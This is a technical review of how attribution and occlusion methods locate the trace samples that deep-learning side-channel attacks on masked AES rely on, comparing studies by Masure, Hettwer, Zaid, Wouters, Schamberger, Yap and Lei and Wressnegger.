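To imitate a chip without masking, Masure and colleagues labelled the traces with z ⊕ r_out, as Benadjila and colleagues had done. About three traces were then enough to identify the key byte. The SNR curve and the gradient both peaked in the nineteenth of the 26 clock cycles in the 700-sample window. Within that cycle, the tallest SNR peak was the second tallest in the gradient, and the tallest gradient peak was the seventh tallest in the SNR. They nevertheless described the peaks as identical. That is fair if the aim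 is to tell a designer which clock cycle leaks, but a sample-by-sample comparison would have shown weaker agreement.

Next they shifted each trace by a random number of samples, up to 100. The SNR curve lost its peaks and stayed between roughly 0.005 and 0.006, which is about the chance level for this many traces. The network still needed fewer than four traces on average. Its average gradient showed a band about 100 samples wide, as expected from shifts of up to that size. The maps of individual traces were more informative, because each had a peak that could be used to estimate that trace's shift. The SNR of the shifted traces could not serve as a reference, so the evidence for the map came from the known size of the shift.

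The masked case gave the most trouble. The network had to predict z itself without the masks, and its first maps were full of what Masure and colleagues called ghost peaks, at samples with no apparent connection to the secret. The loss on the held-back traces fell at first, then rose while the loss on the training traces kept falling, the usual sign that a network is memorising its training data. They retrained the network with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on the held-back traces stops improving, and the main peaks then stood out clearly. In the slides of their talk, the map's scale reaches about 0.0175 with memorisation and about 0.0005 without.

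Although the mismatch with the SNR prompted this change, the stopping rule uses only the loss on held-back traces, so it does not select a network for its agreement with the SNR. The episode also shows that a bad match can come from a fault in the network rather than in the attribution method.

The gradient and the SNR still disagreed in two places after the fix. For the mask r_out, the SNR curve peaked in the sixth and seventh clock cycles, but the gradient peaked only in the sixth. For the masked output z ⊕ r_out, the gradient's main peak was in the twentieth cycle, one later than the SNR's. This shift appeared in every successful map, and Masure and colleagues could not explain it. Their reference covered only these two values. The revised list for ASCAD has eight, so the network may have been using one of the other six, though nobody seems to have shown this. As for the missing peak,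 *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (2024) later reported that attribution-based techniques tend to overlook some sources of leakage.

In one test, Masure and colleagues went beyond visual comparison and checked whether the samples their map had marked, including those in the twentieth cycle, were informative. They picked between 2 and 32 samples, either from the tallest peaks in the gradient or from the tallest in the SNR curves of the two shares, and used them in a template attack. This older method models a few chosen samples with Gaussian distributions. For the same number of samples, the attack needed fewer traces to find the key when the samples were chosen by gradient, except with 32 samples, where the two selections performed about equally.

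The unexplained peaks therefore marked real leakage. Their tentative explanation was that the best pair of samples for predicting a secret need not consist of the best individual sample for each share. The template attack's success is a stronger result than the visual comparisons, and it shows that these samples carry information. But the template attack is a separate model, so its success does not show that the network relied on them.

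### Three methods on four datasets

In 2019 Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu made a broader comparison, computing saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and single-sample occlusion for the same networks. They also devised tests to measure the quality of a map. In the formulas below, f_c(x) is the network's output for class c.

Saliency is the absolute derivative of that output:

r_t = |∂f_c(x) / ∂x_t|

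It differs from Gradient Visualization only in using the class output instead of the loss. The score shows how sensitive the output is to a sample, but not whether the sample's current value counts for or against the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to divide the output itself among the inputs. It starts with the output for the chosen class and passes it back one layer at a time. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i in one layer and w_ij the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next, so that neuron i contributes a_i · w_ij to neuron j. The relevance of neuron i is

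r_i = Σ_j [ a_i·w_ij / (Σ_k a_k·w_kj + ε·sign(Σ_k a_k·w_kj)) ] · r_j

The method divides the relevance of each neuron in the later layer among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and received contributions of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, the two contributing neurons get 1.5 and −0.5. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of ε, the total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the scores of the samples add up to approximately the network's output. Samples with positive scores support the class, and those with negative scores count against it.

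Single-sample occlusion, in the form Hettwer and colleagues used, sets one sample at a time to zero:

r_t = f_c(x) − f_c(x with x_t = 0)

They had rescaled every sample to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so zero was the average value.

For each method, they averaged the maps of 1,000 traces, using the class for the correct key, a choice that Lei and Wressnegger later criticised. They averaged LRP and occlusion scores with their signs and took absolute values only when ranking the samples. A sample that counts for the correct class on some traces and against it on others can therefore rank low even if the network relies on it on every trace.

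The same convolutional design was trained on four sets of traces. The first, AES-Serial, came from an unprotected AES circuit on a programmable chip. The second contained the same traces shifted at random by up to 50 samples. The third was ASCAD. The fourth, AES-RSM, came from a software AES that rotates its masks among a few fixed constants and shuffles the order of its S-box operations.

Hettwer and colleagues compared the maps with Pearson correlation, which is related to SNR and measures the linear relation between a sample and a predicted value. They calculated it without the masks. On ASCAD, the correlation curve showed nothing useful, and the attribution maps looked far better. But masking is designed to defeat correlation computed without the masks, so this result does not show that the maps can match an SNR reference computed with known masks. For that, they used the SNR curves supplied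 with ASCAD. They expected four regions of leakage, two for masks and two for masked S-box outputs, and judged that LRP and occlusion mostly reflected them. Saliency had several additional peaks that the other two methods did not.

On the unprotected circuit, all three maps highlighted the area around sample 800. The saliency map also had a peak in the first half of the trace that matched one in the correlation curve. Hettwer and colleagues examined the circuit's layout and traced the leakage to unintended, heavily loaded wiring between four registers. Four peaks were clear in the correlation curve but less clear in the maps.

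### Removing samples in order of importance

Hettwer and colleagues argued that nobody can reliably tell from a plot alone whether an attribution map marks the right samples in a trace. They therefore ranked the samples in each map from highest to lowest absolute score and tested the ranking on the network.

In one test, they replaced the top-ranked sample in the attack traces with random noise, then the next, and so on for 250 steps, measuring the key rank as they went. The noise had an average of zero and a variance of one, like the rescaled samples. If a map ranks the samples the network relies on highest, the key rank should quickly get worse. In the other test, they set every sample to zero and restored the original values one at a time, starting with the top-ranked sample. With a good map, the key rank should improve quickly. They repeated both tests on five subsets of the attack traces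 and averaged the results.

| Traces | Samples per trace | Training traces | Ranking that did best when noise replaced the top samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-Serial, unprotected | 1,000 | 25,000 | Correlation; saliency was the best of the attribution methods |
| AES-Serial, shifted | 1,000 | 50,000 | The three attribution methods, with similar results |
| ASCAD, masked | 700 | 50,000 | LRP and occlusion over the first samples replaced |
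| AES-RSM, masked and shuffled | 10,000 | 100,000 | Saliency and LRP, with similar results (occlusion not tested) |

The restoring test gave broadly the same picture. On AES-RSM, about 150 of the 10,000 samples were enough to recover the key.

For the unprotected circuit, the correlation curve ranked the samples the network needed better than three maps computed from the network, even though the curve doesn't depend on the network at all. The maps' worse ranking can't be explained by the network using something other than the leakage points, because both tests measure the effect on the network itself. Hettwer and colleagues suggested that the information in these traces is spread over many neighbouring samples, each of which holds little, so removing one at a time changes the output too slightly for occlusion to rank them well. This explains the result for occlusion, but less obviously for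 the other two maps. The way the maps were averaged may also have contributed.

On masked traces, restoring samples is a stricter test of a map than replacing them with noise. A network that combines two shares fails as soon as it loses either one, so replacing samples with noise can ruin the key rank even if the map highlights only one share. A steep curve therefore does not prove that the map highlights both. In the restoring test, the network cannot succeed until it has some samples of each share, so a map that omits one would do badly until many samples had been restored.

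Both tests also depend on the network having learned something useful, as Hettwer and colleagues acknowledged. If it has not, its maps are not evidence of where the chip leaks.

### Input times gradient

A fourth method entered the discussion with Wouters, Arribas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting a Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks*. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of the sample:

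r_t = x_t · ∂f_c(x) / ∂x_t

If the network were a weighted sum, f_c(x) = Σ w_t·x_t, input times gradient would give each sample the score w_t·x_t, its exact share of the total. Setting the sample to zero would reduce the output by the same amount, so occlusion would give the same map. Saliency would give |w_t|, whatever the sample's value. When traces are rescaled so that each sample averages zero, a sample at its average scores zero under input times gradient even if the network is very sensitive to it.

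Input times gradient is also closely tied to LRP. Wouters and colleagues point to work by Ancona and co-authors, who proved that LRP amounts to back-propagation with a modified derivative. To see why, let s_j be the total input of neuron j and σ(s_j) its activation. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a multiplier, r_j = σ(s_j)·m_j, and let ε be negligibly small. The LRP rule then becomes

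m_i = Σ_j w_ij · [σ(s_j) / s_j] · m_j

Ordinary back-propagation has the same form, except that the slope σ′(s_j) replaces the ratio σ(s_j)/s_j. The slope and the ratio are equal for the ReLU, the most common activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Both are 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. So in a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, LRP with negligible ε gives the same map as input times gradient, provided that both start from the class score before it is converted into a probability and that LRP's s_j includes any constant term the neuron adds.

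With other activation functions the maps can differ. The SeLU, for example, curves below zero. At an input of −1 its slope is about 0.65 and its ratio of output to input is about 1.11, so LRP passes back considerably more relevance than the gradient would. On a ReLU network, the two methods may amount to the same method, so agreement between their maps does not count as two pieces of evidence.

### Maps as an argument about network design

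In early 2020, Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues used attribution maps for a new purpose, to develop rules for designing convolutional networks. In *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks*, they used the maps to see how each design choice affected what a network learned.

They considered gradients unsuitable for examining only part of a network, because a gradient describes the network as a whole. A convolutional network has a front part, whose filters pick out features, and a back part of fully connected layers, which combines the features into a prediction. To examine the front part alone, they introduced two plots to side-channel analysis. Weight visualization averages the absolute weights that the back part applies to each position in the front part's output. Their heatmaps average the outputs of all the filters in one layer.

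Zaid and colleagues trained networks with filters of different lengths on an unprotected chip with a strong signal (maximum SNR 2.28) and compared the weight plots with the SNR curve. Short filters gave narrow peaks at the leakage points, while longer filters gave lower, wider ones. They called this spreading "entanglement" and took the height of the weights as a measure of the network's confidence in its detection of the leakage. Adding convolutional blocks also shrank the weights. They concluded that for aligned traces a designer should use a single block and filters as short as possible, even of length one.

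The networks they built this way were small and worked well. On ASCAD, their network had 16,960 adjustable parameters and needed 191 traces to find the key byte, whereas the original network had over 66 million parameters and needed 1,146 traces.

The researchers' handling of disagreements between a map and the SNR tells us more about attribution. On traces from a public contest, the weights and the gradient peaked in the same places, which the researchers took as confirmation that the whole network worked. On AES_HD, a set of traces from an unprotected circuit, the SNR showed leakage between samples 950 and 1,050. Only the weights matched it, so the researchers concluded that the back part of the network needed improvement. On ASCAD, both plots marked an area between samples 380 and 450 where the SNR curve showed nothing. The researchers reported that the network had detected more points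 of interest than the mask and the masked value, without blaming the network or doubting the plots.

Each of these readings is possible, and the one for ASCAD seems more plausible now that analysts know of further leaking values. But without a rule fixed in advance, someone comparing the maps by eye can explain any outcome. On AES_HD, the gradient could equally have been wrong, since the network found the key with about 1,050 traces, while earlier work needed 25,000.

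### The reply from Wouters and colleagues

Wouters and colleagues reran the published code and accepted that the networks performed well, but disputed the explanation. They objected that weight visualization describes positions inside the network, not samples in the trace. Before the data reach the fully connected layers, the filters mix neighbouring samples and pooling, an averaging step, reduces the number of values. A wide peak in the weights may therefore mean only that information about one sample is spread across many positions.

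To check this, they took the network for the contest traces and changed only the filter length, from 1 to 100. The weight plot spread out, as Zaid and colleagues had found. Input times gradient, which follows the output back to the actual samples, picked out the relevant points clearly at both lengths. The network with long filters recovered the key at least as well as the one with short filters, which suggests that the spreading did not harm it.

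Wouters and colleagues also had a simpler explanation for the filters of length one. They suspected that the layer merely rescaled the traces. Each filter has just two parameters, a weight w and a constant b, and turns every sample x into σ(wx + b). They removed the layer and retrained the networks on rescaled traces. The smaller networks performed about as well with 52 per cent fewer parameters on average. The ASCAD network shrank from 16,960 parameters to 6,436.

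On shifted ASCAD traces, networks with very short filters failed to learn, and adding a convolutional block improved a network that had previously failed. Both findings contradict the conclusions drawn from the weight plots, though Wouters and colleagues also reduced the pooling to make room for the extra block.

These tests are good evidence because they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a map. The experimenters changed the network, retrained it and measured the key rank. When Wouters and colleagues assessed the attribution methods themselves, they compared the plots by eye, as everyone else did, and judged that established methods gave similar or better results than weight visualization.

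Wouters and colleagues did find a use for maps of single traces. Zaid and colleagues had recommended filters half as long as the largest shift in the traces. In AES_RD, a dataset from a chip that inserts random delays, input times gradient showed that the relevant points in two traces were at least 1,000 samples apart, so by that rule the filter length should be 500. Zaid and colleagues had used 50, and Wouters and colleagues found that even a length of 2 worked.

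In June 2020, Zaid and colleagues replied to the criticism in *Understanding Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks* (Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues, 2020), which attributes the critique to "wrong assumptions and misinterpretations" and calls many of its claims unfounded.

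## Occlusion studies: which samples a trained network needs

The most convincing evidence in the dispute over network design came from changing the networks and measuring the key rank again. Occlusion studies keep the trained network fixed and change the traces instead. Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu changed one sample at a time. Schamberger, Egger and Tebelmann later hid longer stretches of the trace in *Hide and Seek* (2023). Schamberger's dissertation, *Advances of Side-Channel Analysis in the Areas of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), reports these experiments in detail.

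Schamberger turned to occlusion because gradient methods had given unsatisfactory results. Schamberger computed saliency, input times gradient and LRP maps for four networks trained on ASCAD, and found many peaks that were hard to tell apart. For one network, each of the three methods marked different samples. The maps also did not show which samples the network combined to get past the masking.

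Two of the four networks were slightly modified versions of Benadjila and colleagues' design, with 43.6 million trainable parameters for the fixed-key traces and 66.7 million for the variable-key traces. The other two came from an automated search and had only 79,439 and 70,492 parameters. Schamberger trained each network on either 48,000 fixed-key traces or 100,000 variable-key traces.

### Sliding a window along the trace

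The experimenter first runs the trained network on intact attack traces and notes how many it needs to reach a key rank of 0. The experimenter then overwrites a window of neighbouring samples in every attack trace, runs the same network again and follows the key rank as the traces accumulate. The test is repeated with the window moved by one sample each time. A 50-sample window has 651 positions on a 700-sample trace, so a full scan takes 651 attacks.

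If the key rank no longer reaches 0 with the window occluded, the network needs samples in that window to recover the key. If the rank still reaches 0 but only after more traces, the window contains samples that are useful but not necessary.

Windows narrower than 10 samples barely changed the result on either set of traces. Schamberger attributes this to the measuring equipment, which smooths the signal and spreads each leak over many samples of a clock cycle, so the neighbours of a hidden sample can replace it. Schamberger concludes in the dissertation that hiding single samples is unsuitable for traces. This is true for key rank, which is a coarse measure, but Hettwer and colleagues had recorded the change in the network's output, which can reveal effects too small to prevent key recovery.

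Schamberger mostly used windows one clock cycle wide, which meant 50 samples for the fixed-key traces and 125 for the variable-key ones. (Masure and colleagues had counted 26 clock cycles in the 700 samples, or about 27 samples per cycle. The published sampling rate is unreliable, and Schamberger settled on the value that seemed most convincing.)

### What to put in the window

Occlusion studies on photographs usually cover part of the image with a grey patch, and the equivalent in a trace is a run of zeros. Schamberger compared zeros with three alternatives: a constant equal to the average of all samples in all training traces, random noise with the same average and spread as the training data, and the sample-wise average, which replaces each sample with the average at that position across the training traces.

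A good replacement should leave the key rank roughly unchanged when the window covers nothing important and worsen it when the window covers a leak. Widening the window over the leak should worsen the rank further. Schamberger tested this with the larger networks, trained to predict the number of ones in the S-box output. On the fixed-key traces, one window was centred on sample 150, where several values leak, and another on sample 380, where there is no significant leakage. On the variable-key traces, the corresponding centres were samples 175 and 600.

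Only the sample-wise average behaved as required on both sets of traces. With the other replacements, the result depended more on where the window began and ended than on how much it covered. This is probably because traces have a characteristic shape, which the sample-wise average roughly preserves, while a flat or noisy replacement creates a jump at each edge of the window. The zeros used by Hettwer and colleagues were already sample-wise averages, so this objection does not apply to their work.

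With this replacement, all four networks needed two regions of the trace when they were trained on the S-box output itself. The masks leak in the first region, around sample 150 in the fixed-key traces and 200 in the variable-key traces. The masked S-box output leaks in the second, around samples 525 and 1,050 respectively. The small fixed-key network also relied on samples near 100 and 580, where the same values leak again. Schamberger compared these regions with the leakage curves by eye, so there is no score to compare with other methods. The curves showed CPOI, the statistic that Egger and colleagues had used instead of SNR.

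### Hiding two windows at once

Hiding one window at a time can miss a leak that the network has learned in more than one place, so Schamberger also hid windows in pairs. The table shows why pairs help, for an idealised network that either has enough information to find the key or does not.

| Where the network finds the secret | Single windows that defeat it | Pairs needed when no single window is enough |
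|---|---|---|
| One sample that leaks the secret itself | That sample | None |
| Two samples that each leak the secret itself | None | Both samples |
| One mask sample and one masked-value sample | Either sample | None |
| Two samples of the mask and one of the masked value | The masked value | Both mask samples |
| Two complete pairs of shares | None | One share from each pair |

First-order and second-order leakage therefore produce different patterns, as long as the network has no more than two copies of any leaked value. If it has three, occluding a pair of windows still leaves one copy intact.

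The number of window pairs to test rises quickly as the step size shrinks. On the variable-key traces, Schamberger moved the windows in steps of 20 samples, which gives 64 positions and about 2,000 pairs. Steps of one sample would have required more than 800,000 pairs.

For the usual third byte, hiding either the masks or the masked output defeated the larger variable-key network. The key rank worsened significantly when a second window also covered the masked S-box input p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in, near sample 400. Hiding r_in, near sample 1,300, also had a significant effect. Schamberger concluded that the network used the masked input and r_in as well as the shares of the S-box output.

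The network trained on the fourth byte behaved differently. It needed the masked S-box input, near sample 450, but could mostly make up for the loss of the masked S-box output after 1,500 traces. It had learned r_in in two places, near samples 950 and 1,300, and hiding r_in made it fail only when both places were hidden. This matches the fourth row of the table.

For the sixth byte, hiding any single window had little effect, so a map drawn from single windows would be almost blank. Hiding the regions around 1,050 and 1,200 together made the attack worse. Schamberger suggests that the masked output leaks in both regions, while the byte's own mask leaks in more than two clock cycles, so hiding two windows cannot remove all of the mask's leakage. But the dissertation also reports first-order leakage for this byte, and two samples that each leaked the secret itself would produce the same pattern.

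### Key Guessing Occlusion

In *OccPoIs* (2023), Yap, Bhasin and Picek asked how few samples a trained network needs. Their method, Key Guessing Occlusion, removes samples one at a time and restores each one only if the network fails without it.

The search starts with all the samples in random order. It sets the first one to zero in every attack trace, runs the network and calculates the guessing entropy, which is the key rank averaged over repeated attacks. If the result is below 1, the network can still find the key and the sample stays at zero. Otherwise the search restores the sample's original values. It then moves on to the next sample, leaving the removed samples at zero. After testing every sample, it shuffles the ones it restored and tests them again, because a sample that seemed necessary earlier may no longer be needed. It stops when a whole pass removes nothing. Yap and colleagues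 call the remaining samples OccPoIs, for occluded points of interest.

Suppose a mask leaks equally well at samples A and B, and the masked value leaks only at C. The search removes whichever of A and B it reaches first, since the other can replace it. It therefore ends with either A and C or B and C, and both answers are correct. The result is a set from which no single sample can be removed, and Yap and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several such sets. They call the result the smallest one, but a search that never restores a removed sample cannot guarantee that.

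They tested the method on four sets of traces and then ran a template attack on the remaining samples, a check that Masure and colleagues had also used. For comparison, they ran the template attack on the same number of top-ranked samples from seven other selection methods, including saliency, LRP and single-sample occlusion.

| Traces | Samples per trace | Samples kept | Traces the template attack needed | Traces needed with the best rival selection | Search time (hours) |
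|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipWhisperer, unprotected | 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 26.3 |
| AES_HD, unprotected | 1,250 | 1 | 6,176 | 2,265 | 44.9 |
| ASCAD fixed key, masked | 700 | 5 | 313 | 367 | 21.3 |
| ASCAD variable key, masked | 1,400 | 6 | 42,991 | 7,184 | 227.7 |

The template attack found the key on all four datasets, so the kept samples together contain enough information to reveal it. On AES_HD, however, all the other selections did better.

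On the fixed-key ASCAD traces, five samples chosen by saliency, LRP or single-sample occlusion did not reveal the key even with 10,000 traces. This is limited evidence against those maps, because the five highest-scoring samples in a good map could all belong to one share, and no attack can recover the secret from one share. Key Guessing Occlusion cannot select samples from only one share, because it checks after every removal that the network still works.

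### Where the remaining samples lie

Yap and colleagues compared the kept samples with correlation curves for known internal values, not with SNR. In AES_HD, the only sample kept was number 969, which correlates strongly with the target value. It lies between samples 950 and 1,050, where Zaid and colleagues had found leakage with SNR but not with their gradient.

In the fixed-key ASCAD traces, the kept samples were 149, 168, 179, 515 and 516. They correlate with the masks and the masked S-box outputs, and lie in the two regions that Schamberger had identified using windows. Both output pairs leak at these samples, and Yap and colleagues could not determine whether the network used one pair or both.

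In the variable-key traces, sample 445 leaks the masked S-box input, and samples 699, 880, 914 and 1,318 leak its mask, r_in. A network can therefore find the key from the masked input and its mask, a pair that the original analysis of ASCAD left out. The sixth kept sample, 988, did not correlate strongly with any of the tested values.

The ChipWhisperer traces, from an unprotected chip, gave a similarly puzzling result. A network trained on the number of ones in the S-box output kept sample 4,922, which correlates strongly with that number. But a network trained on the full output value kept sample 1,365, which correlates very weakly with its target, even though the neighbouring samples correlate strongly.

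Yap and colleagues concluded that in both cases the network extracts complex information about the secret that correlation misses. The argument is strong for sample 1,365, because all the other samples were zero and the network had no other source for the key. Correlation detects only linear relationships, so an SNR curve might still have shown a peak at that sample. The argument is weaker for sample 988, because the network had five other samples and may have needed 988 only to cancel noise in one of them.

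The length of training also affected how many samples the search kept. When Yap and colleagues stopped training as soon as the network could find the key, to avoid memorisation, the search kept 31 samples of the fixed-key traces instead of 5, and 36 of the variable-key traces instead of 6. The network design and the chip were the same, so the number of samples kept is a poor measure of how many places leak.

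They also shifted the masked fixed-key traces at random. The search then kept 32 samples at one level of shifting and 60 at double that level. Most of these samples scored highly on a saliency map, but a few, including sample 4 at the lower level, had some of the lowest saliency scores, so an evaluator who trusted the map might have dismissed them.

### Missing marks at known leakage points

The SNR reference for the fixed-key traces has peaks at many samples that Key Guessing Occlusion discarded. The network found the key without these samples, so an attribution map that shows no attribution at some of them may be correct, but a score based on the reference would count each of those samples as a miss.

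The network may still use samples that the search discards, however. The search finds samples that are enough for the network when all the others are set to zero, but on intact traces the same network may use many more and find the key sooner. Hiding single windows has the same limitation, as the sixth byte showed. Hiding one copy of a leak may have no effect even if the network normally uses every copy, so the experimenter has to hide the copies together to test whether the network uses the leak.

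Whether a sample counts as necessary also depends on how many traces the attack may use. Schamberger's study and Yap and colleagues' study used small fixed-key networks with nearly the same design, but only Schamberger's network seemed to rely on samples near 100 and 580. The difference may arise because the networks were trained separately, but it may also reflect the trace limits, which were 1,000 in Schamberger's study and 10,000 in Yap and colleagues'. A network that needs 3,000 traces when a window of samples is occluded would fail under the first limit and pass under the second.

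### Traces unlike the training data

Both methods give a network traces unlike those it was trained on, so a failure may be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the lost information.

Schamberger's control windows address this objection by hiding a region without significant leakage. This had little effect when the hidden samples were replaced with the sample-wise average, but the other replacements gave inconsistent results. The objection is therefore justified for zeros in uncentred traces, and much less serious for the sample-wise average, at least at the places tested.

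Key Guessing Occlusion sets nearly the whole trace to zero, and Yap and colleagues did not compare zero with other values. But the zeroed samples can hardly reveal the secret, so if the network still finds the key, the remaining samples must contain it. It is less certain that the network needs every remaining sample, because setting a sample to zero removes its information and may also disturb the network. Sample 988 might have been kept because of such a disturbance. The template attack avoids this problem because it builds a new model from the chosen samples and does not use occluded traces.

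Another reply is to hide samples during training too, so that the network gets used to occlusion. Strieder and Pfanz (2024), in *Cover to Uncover*, did this with AES traces from a 2018 contest and found that the network then drew partly on samples that had been unimportant before. This supports the idea that traces contain spare information that a network can leave unused. It also means that training with occlusion produces a different network, so its map cannot show what the original relied on. For networks that are already trained, they proposed filling the window with uniformly random values, which worked especially well for small windows.

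## LeaX, 2025: explaining every class instead of the correct key

Strieder and Pfanz trained a new network on altered traces, so their results were no longer tied to the original network. Lei and Wressnegger's method, LeaX, first computes an attribution map from the original network and retrains on altered traces only as a last step, to check that map. They designed LeaX for masked chips, where they found that earlier attribution maps had missed the leakage points.

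On ASCAD, the LeaX paper judges maps against the SNR curves of two values, a mask and the S-box output under that mask, and calls these curves the ground truth. The revised list of leaking values for ASCAD has eight entries, so a map may be right to highlight some samples where both curves are flat.

### The case against averaging over the correct key

Lei and Wressnegger first reject maps of single traces, using Gradient Visualization as their example. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to Masure and colleagues' own map, which was averaged over many traces and showed the main leakage points.

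The main target of the criticism is the averaging that Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu used in 2019. Let h(x, c) be the map that an attribution method gives for trace x and class c, and let z_i be the correct value for trace i. The averaged map over N traces is

e_key = (1/N) · Σ_i h(x_i, z_i)

The correct value changes with the plaintext, so this average combines maps for different classes. Lei and Wressnegger call it key-focused because the correct key determines which class is explained for each trace. They object that evidence for the other classes also affects the network's output and can hide the samples that point to the correct one. They add that a network can predict the wrong value while still relying on the right samples, so there is no need to explain only the correct value.

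LeaX therefore explains one fixed class c at a time, over all the traces:

e_c = (1/N) · Σ_i h′(x_i, c)

Here h′ is a class-discriminative method, which subtracts the influence of the other classes. The result is 256 maps, one per class. The map for class c averages over all the traces, although the chip handled the value c in only about one trace in 256.

Lei and Wressnegger defend explaining every class by analogy with key recovery, in which all classes in all traces contribute to the ranking of the key candidates. The analogy is loose because key recovery adds up the probabilities of the classes that a candidate key predicts from the plaintexts, and LeaX drops this link to the plaintext. Adding up the probability of one fixed class over random plaintexts would reveal nothing about the key. LeaX may still be a good way to find the samples a network responds to, but the experiments have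 to show that.

### Subtracting the other classes

For h′, LeaX uses contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP), which Gu, Yang and Tresp developed for photographs in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They computed ordinary relevance maps for three well-known image networks and found that the maps for different classes, even randomly chosen ones, were almost identical. They attribute this to relevance passing back only through active neurons, which are the same whichever class is being explained.

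CLRP keeps the propagation rule and changes the starting values. Let g_j(x) be the network's score for class j before it converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary propagation for class c starts with g_c(x) at class c and zero everywhere else. With C classes, CLRP starts with

R_j = g_c(x) if j = c

R_j = −g_c(x) / (C − 1) for every other class j

The starting values add up to zero. With 256 classes and a score of 5.1 for class c, each of the other 255 classes starts at −0.02.

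Suppose a network with three classes adds up contributions from two samples. Sample A contributes 3 to every class, and sample B contributes 1 only to class 1. The score of class 1 is 4, and ordinary propagation gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 1, although A does not help distinguish the classes. CLRP starts with 4 at class 1 and −2 at each of the other two classes, whose scores come entirely from A. This gives A a relevance of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and B a relevance of 1.

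Gu and colleagues then set negative values to zero. Lei and Wressnegger keep them, because their next step depends on the signs.

It is unclear how far the finding about photographs applies to traces. In most layers, Gu and colleagues used a propagation rule that counts only positive weights. Hettwer and colleagues' rule counts both positive and negative weights, so its maps may differ more between classes.

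### Choosing between two opposite maps

Averaging the 256 class maps would largely erase them, because positive and negative values cancel across classes. The formula suggests this cancellation because, if all the scores were equal, each class's propagated relevance would enter the sum once with full weight and 255 times with a weight of −1/255, so its total weight would be zero. Lei and Wressnegger also observed that the maps form two opposing groups, with high peaks in one where the other has deep troughs.

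LeaX measures the Euclidean distance between every two maps (32,640 pairs) and picks the pair furthest apart. Either map might be an outlier, so LeaX gathers the nearest neighbours of each, five by default, and takes the map at the centre of each group. The two central maps are the candidates, e_a and e_b. Taking the central map also worked reasonably well with neighbourhoods of up to 140 maps, but averaging a large neighbourhood flattened the peaks.

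The maps alone do not show which candidate marks the leakage, so LeaX tests both in a procedure called Take and Retrain. For a candidate map e and a threshold α between 0 and 1, it keeps the samples

T = { t : e[t] > α · max(e) }

For example, if the highest peak is 0.5 and α is 0.7, the experimenter keeps every sample that scores above 0.35 and cuts the rest from the training and test traces. The experimenter then trains a new network of the same design with a smaller input and counts how many traces the network needs to reach a key rank of 0. The experimenter repeats this with α in steps of 0.1 and plots the number of traces, as a fraction of the maximum allowed, against α. The score is the area under this curve. A score near 0 means few traces were enough at nearly every threshold, and a score of 1 means every attack failed. The candidate with the lower score becomes the final map.

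The candidates are near-opposites, so a sample with a positive score in e_a usually has a negative score in e_b. The network trained on e_b therefore gets mostly the samples that e_a leaves out, which makes testing one candidate roughly a removal test of the other.

### Scores on three datasets

Lei and Wressnegger tested a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and a convolutional network on each of three datasets, using designs from earlier work. The traces in DPA_v4, a dataset from a public contest, come from a masked smart card, but the masks are known and researchers often treat the dataset as unprotected. Its traces contain three groups of samples that leak the same S-box output.

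| Traces | Network | Score of the chosen map | Score of the rejected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, masked | Perceptron | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| ASCAD, masked | Convolutional | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| AES_HD, unprotected | Perceptron | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| AES_HD, unprotected | Convolutional | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| DPA_v4, masks known | Perceptron | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| DPA_v4, masks known | Convolutional | 0.07 | 0.40 |

On ASCAD, the perceptron's map peaked near samples 180 and 514, where the mask and the masked output leak. The retrained networks failed once α reached 0.7, because the samples near 180 began to fall below the threshold. For the convolutional network, the failure occurred only at 0.9, when the mask's leak near sample 149 fell below the threshold. On AES_HD, the perceptron's map had a high peak near sample 960, where the SNR curve also peaks.

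The ASCAD peaks are close to the samples that Yap and colleagues' search kept on the fixed-key traces. Their search is better evidence that networks rely on these samples than the retraining scores are, because it did not retrain the network. However, the two studies used different networks.

The scores are hard to compare. The convolutional network's map kept both ASCAD shares up to a higher threshold than the perceptron's but scored worse, because the score also depends on how many traces each successful attack needs. Comparisons between datasets are even less informative. The rejected maps for DPA_v4 scored better than the chosen maps for ASCAD, probably because a network can find the key in DPA_v4 from any one of three groups of samples.

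To test whether the contrast between classes matters, Lei and Wressnegger replaced CLRP with other methods for the ASCAD perceptron. With input times gradient, the chosen map scored 0.80 and the rejected one 0.95. The retrained networks were already failing at an α of 0.4, and neither map marked the masked output at sample 514. Another class-discriminative method, from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), scored 0.62 and 0.99, slightly better than CLRP.

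The comparison with input times gradient isolates the effect of the contrast only if the perceptron uses ReLUs, because with other activation functions the two methods also differ in their propagation rules.

Contrasting the classes was not enough by itself. When Lei and Wressnegger averaged CLRP maps over the correct key, the perceptron's map marked samples 200 to 300 and 600 to 700, and the convolutional network's marked 200 to 300 and 400 to 500. They describe these markings as mistakes. Computing a map for each of the 256 possible keys and selecting two opposing candidates did not help either.

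They compared these key-focused maps with the two SNR curves by eye, and gave no retraining scores for these or the earlier studies' maps. Their claim to outperform earlier methods therefore depends largely on comparing plots, as in the 2019 and 2020 studies. The test with input times gradient is better evidence because it gives a score, but it covers only one network on one dataset.

### Information in the samples and use by the network

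Retraining cannot establish which samples the original network used. If a new network finds the key from the kept samples, those samples contain enough information, but the original network may have used others. Lei and Wressnegger nevertheless write that comparing the retrained networks identifies the candidate that shows "the leakage points used by the original model".

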